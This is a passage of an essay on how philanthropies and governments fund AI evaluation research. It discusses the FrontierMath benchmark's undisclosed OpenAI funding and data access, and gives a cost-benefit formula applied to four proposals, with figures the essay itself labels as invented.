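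Some of the money went to people who also build agents. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records a grant of $1,045,620 in May 2024 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of SWE-bench. Another $547,452 went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of office and programming work, led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an open-source coding agent. One critic objected that both professors were advancing capabilities. A defender replied that a funder can easily check whether it got a good benchmark, so the grants need not pay for the recipients' other work. But Open Philanthropy had acknowledged that grantees would put some effort into making agents capable, because a weak agent would understate what models can do.

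Research on evaluation methods can cost less. Good Ventures lists a grant of $680,000 over two years for Daniel Kang, a professor who studies what capability benchmarks really measure. It came through a separate call on AI governance.

### What other funders require

The largest of these sums came from the Audacious Project, which gathers money from several donors. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). About $17 million of this was for METR. RAND's *Canary* says the two organisations aim to develop tests to use before AI systems are released and to share the results with other researchers.

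One risk of funding evaluation is paying for work that a company would have done anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has a condition that guards against this. The institute's *Grants* page lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The fund has £5 million in total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

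In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered grants in two sizes: up to $1 million, and $1 million to $5 million or more. It warned that proposals for benchmarks would fail without a credible argument that the benchmarks were valid and would remain so once developers optimised for them. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* calls tests that still work under such optimisation "strategy-proof" and treats building them as an unsolved problem. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, also from Schmidt Sciences, lists projects including a toolkit for building valid benchmarks and two studies of contamination.

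The European Commission will keep its new evaluation tools private, according to a tender notice on AuftragSelect, a procurement site. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes the €9.08 million tender, which is meant to help the AI Office assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces.

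AI developers also pay for some public research. In late 2023, they and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. A shared fund gives no single company control of a test, whereas a company that pays for a whole benchmark can ask for much more control over it.

### FrontierMath: when a developer pays

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public had not known of OpenAI's role until then.

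Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, and not systematically.

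OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although outsiders would still have struggled to check whether OpenAI kept it. Nobody could independently confirm o3's score because the held-out set was not ready. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet.

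Even a developer that keeps such a promise can use the test to build better models. With the problems and answers on its own computers, it can test dozens of small experimental models and unfinished versions of a large one, then keep whichever changes helped. It can also check whether an automatic grader scores correct proofs above plausible wrong ones, and use that grader in training. If an outside group runs the test once on each finished model, the developer gets only one score per model, after making most of these choices. OpenAI's rivals had no access to the problems, so they were in that position.

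OpenAI probably benefited only modestly. It said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, which is plausible because Epoch AI's mathematicians had finished the problems only shortly before the announcement. OpenAI could also have hired its own mathematicians. One outsider estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is little for a company of that size. If hiring mathematicians would have taken four months, the deal gave OpenAI one source of feedback about mathematics four months earlier and sped up AI progress as a whole by far less than that.

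The damage to trust may have been greater. Some contributors had thought they were building a warning system that no AI company could practise on, and might have refused to help OpenAI. Epoch AI says it approached several funders before it made the deal. A philanthropist could therefore have paid for the whole benchmark with one grant well within the range of the 2025 call, and kept the problems from every developer.

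Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish those arrangements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Contributors and readers can judge the arrangement, but OpenAI still has the advantage that this access gives it.

The problems also contained many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Like the original SWE-bench, the faulty version was good enough for comparing models but understated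 what they could do. Open Philanthropy, a safety funder, had paid for some checking 15 months before the corrections. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* records that it gave $70,000 in March 2025 for a human baseline and for tests of whether the benchmark fully captured models' abilities.

### Questions to ask before paying

A funder can begin with Ngo's advice to work out what response a test should trigger. A useful answer identifies who will see the result and how a high or low result would change what they do. "Informing policymakers" is too vague. The funder can then ask those people whether they would act that way.

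It also matters who would adopt the score as a target, and whether competing on it would make models safer or only more capable.

FrontierMath shows why "held out" needs a precise definition. The contract should specify who owns the tasks, who can see the questions and answers, who runs the test, and how often a developer may request a score. The limit on requests matters because a company that can get a score every day can use the scores to improve its models' results on the test without seeing it.

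A funder should estimate separately how much of the benefit and how much of the harm would have happened without the grant. Even if a company would have funded the work anyway, its private tests might have left the public no better informed.

Finally, funders can consider what else the money could buy. Some grantmakers do this by requiring each proposal to be better than the weakest grant they would still be willing to make.

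### Four proposals compared

These questions can be combined into a rough calculation:

value per $1 million = [*pB* − *w*(1 − *f*)*A*] / cost in millions of dollars

Here *p* is the chance that the work changes a safety decision, and *B* is how many days of progress on a safeguard that change would add beyond what would have happened anyway. *A* is the number of days by which the work would speed up AI if companies had nothing similar, and *f* is the share of that speedup that would have happened without the grant, because companies had similar tools or would have built them. *w* is the number of days of progress on one safeguard needed to make up for AI arriving one day sooner.

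All the numbers below are invented for illustration, with *w* set at 5, but the costs are close to the Princeton grant, the roughly €1.8 million for the weapons part of the European tender, Kang's grant and the Challenge Fund's maximum.

| Proposal | Cost | *p* | *B* | *A* | *f* | Value per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding benchmark | $1.0 million | 5% | 60 days | 1 day | 80% | 2.0 days |
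| Held-out biological-risk trial | $2.0 million | 20% | 100 days | 0.1 days | 50% | 9.9 days |
| Audit of existing alignment tests | $0.7 million | 20% | 50 days | 0.2 days | 50% | 13.6 days |
| General statistics toolkit | $0.3 million | 10% | 40 days | 0.6 days | 50% | 8.3 days |

The audit's expected benefit is 20% of 50 days, or 10 days. The harm is 5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5 days. Dividing the remaining 9.5 days by the cost of $0.7 million gives 13.6 days per $1 million.

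The coding benchmark has a low *p* because few safety decisions depend directly on a programming score. It has a high *f* because companies with large coding businesses already have better sources of feedback. The biological trial costs the most but bears on a specific decision about safeguards. The audit could stop companies and researchers from relying on tests that measure the wrong thing. The toolkit is cheap, and anyone can use it, including a developer choosing between two versions of a model.

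The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Coding benchmark | Biological trial | Alignment audit | Statistics toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2.0 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Developers add biological safeguards anyway (trial's *p* = 5%) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| A regulator waits for proof of danger (trial's *p* = 40%) | 2.0 | 19.9 | 13.6 | 8.3 |
| Companies mostly ignore the audit (audit's *p* = 5%) | 2.0 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
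| Companies have nothing similar (*f* = 0 for all) | −2.0 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Acceleration is three times as harmful (*w* = 15) | 0.0 | 9.6 | 12.1 | −1.7 |

The top of the ranking depends on whether anyone acts on the results. The biological trial ranks anywhere from first to third, depending on who would use it. It would probably change little at Anthropic or OpenAI, which have already added such safeguards without waiting for proof, and much more at a regulator that has to wait for proof. The audit's rank depends just as much on whether people would act on its results, and one reason to doubt they would is that people kept using BBQ accuracy after the safetywashing study.

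Assumptions about acceleration mainly affect the results for the coding benchmark and the toolkit. If acceleration is assumed to be three times as harmful, the toolkit drops from third place to last and does more harm than good. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for statistics needed for safety decisions, such as the number of participants in a trial, and leaving out tools for comparing nearly identical models.

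Even if keeping the coding tasks private prevented any acceleration, that proposal's value would rise only to 3 days per $1 million, because its expected benefit is so small. Someone who thinks coding scores strongly influence governments would disagree about *p* and could reasonably rank the benchmark much higher.

### The case for funding other safety work

Suppose the funder's next-best grant is worth 10 days per $1 million. With the original numbers, only the audit is clearly better than that grant, and the biological trial is too close to it to say which is better.

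Other safety work could easily pass that mark, because much of it doesn't depend on somebody else's decision. Better computer security makes a model harder to steal even if no regulator reads a report about it. A $1 million security project with a 50% chance of bringing a safeguard forward by 40 days would be worth an expected 20 days, more than any of the four proposals in the table. Research on monitoring and isolation has a similar advantage at a company that has already agreed to use it.

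Another test may be the wrong remedy when the problem is getting people to act. One critic of AI safety grantmaking argues that the field already has about a dozen good policy ideas but too few people to turn them into bills and argue for them. The critic blames grantmaking teams in which academic thinkers outnumber political advocates by four to one. If the evidence already justifies a rule and nobody is drafting it, paying someone to draft it will probably do more good than paying for a more precise measurement.

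There is also evidence of unmet demand for funding elsewhere. The Alignment Project, a coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications for research on making AI follow human intentions. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million in total support, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. At the average grant of about £450,000, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, though the reviewers may have had good reasons to reject them. The institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

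But a lack of money doesn't always limit this work. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months, and said it could spend substantially more if it received enough good applications. A funder in that position can pay for an audit without turning down a good security project. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood is a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan also reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public. If that money arrives, there will be a greater shortage of skilled people than of grants.

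How much a grant takes away from other safety research then depends on what the researchers would otherwise do. An audit by university statisticians who would not otherwise work on AI takes away little. A biological trial run by people who would otherwise be securing models against theft takes away much more, even if the two grants are the same size.

Other safety research can also speed up AI capabilities. One Alignment Project grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. They will also test whether a change in model design makes training faster and improves performance. Funders should therefore ask the same questions about acceleration when they consider alternatives to evaluation research.
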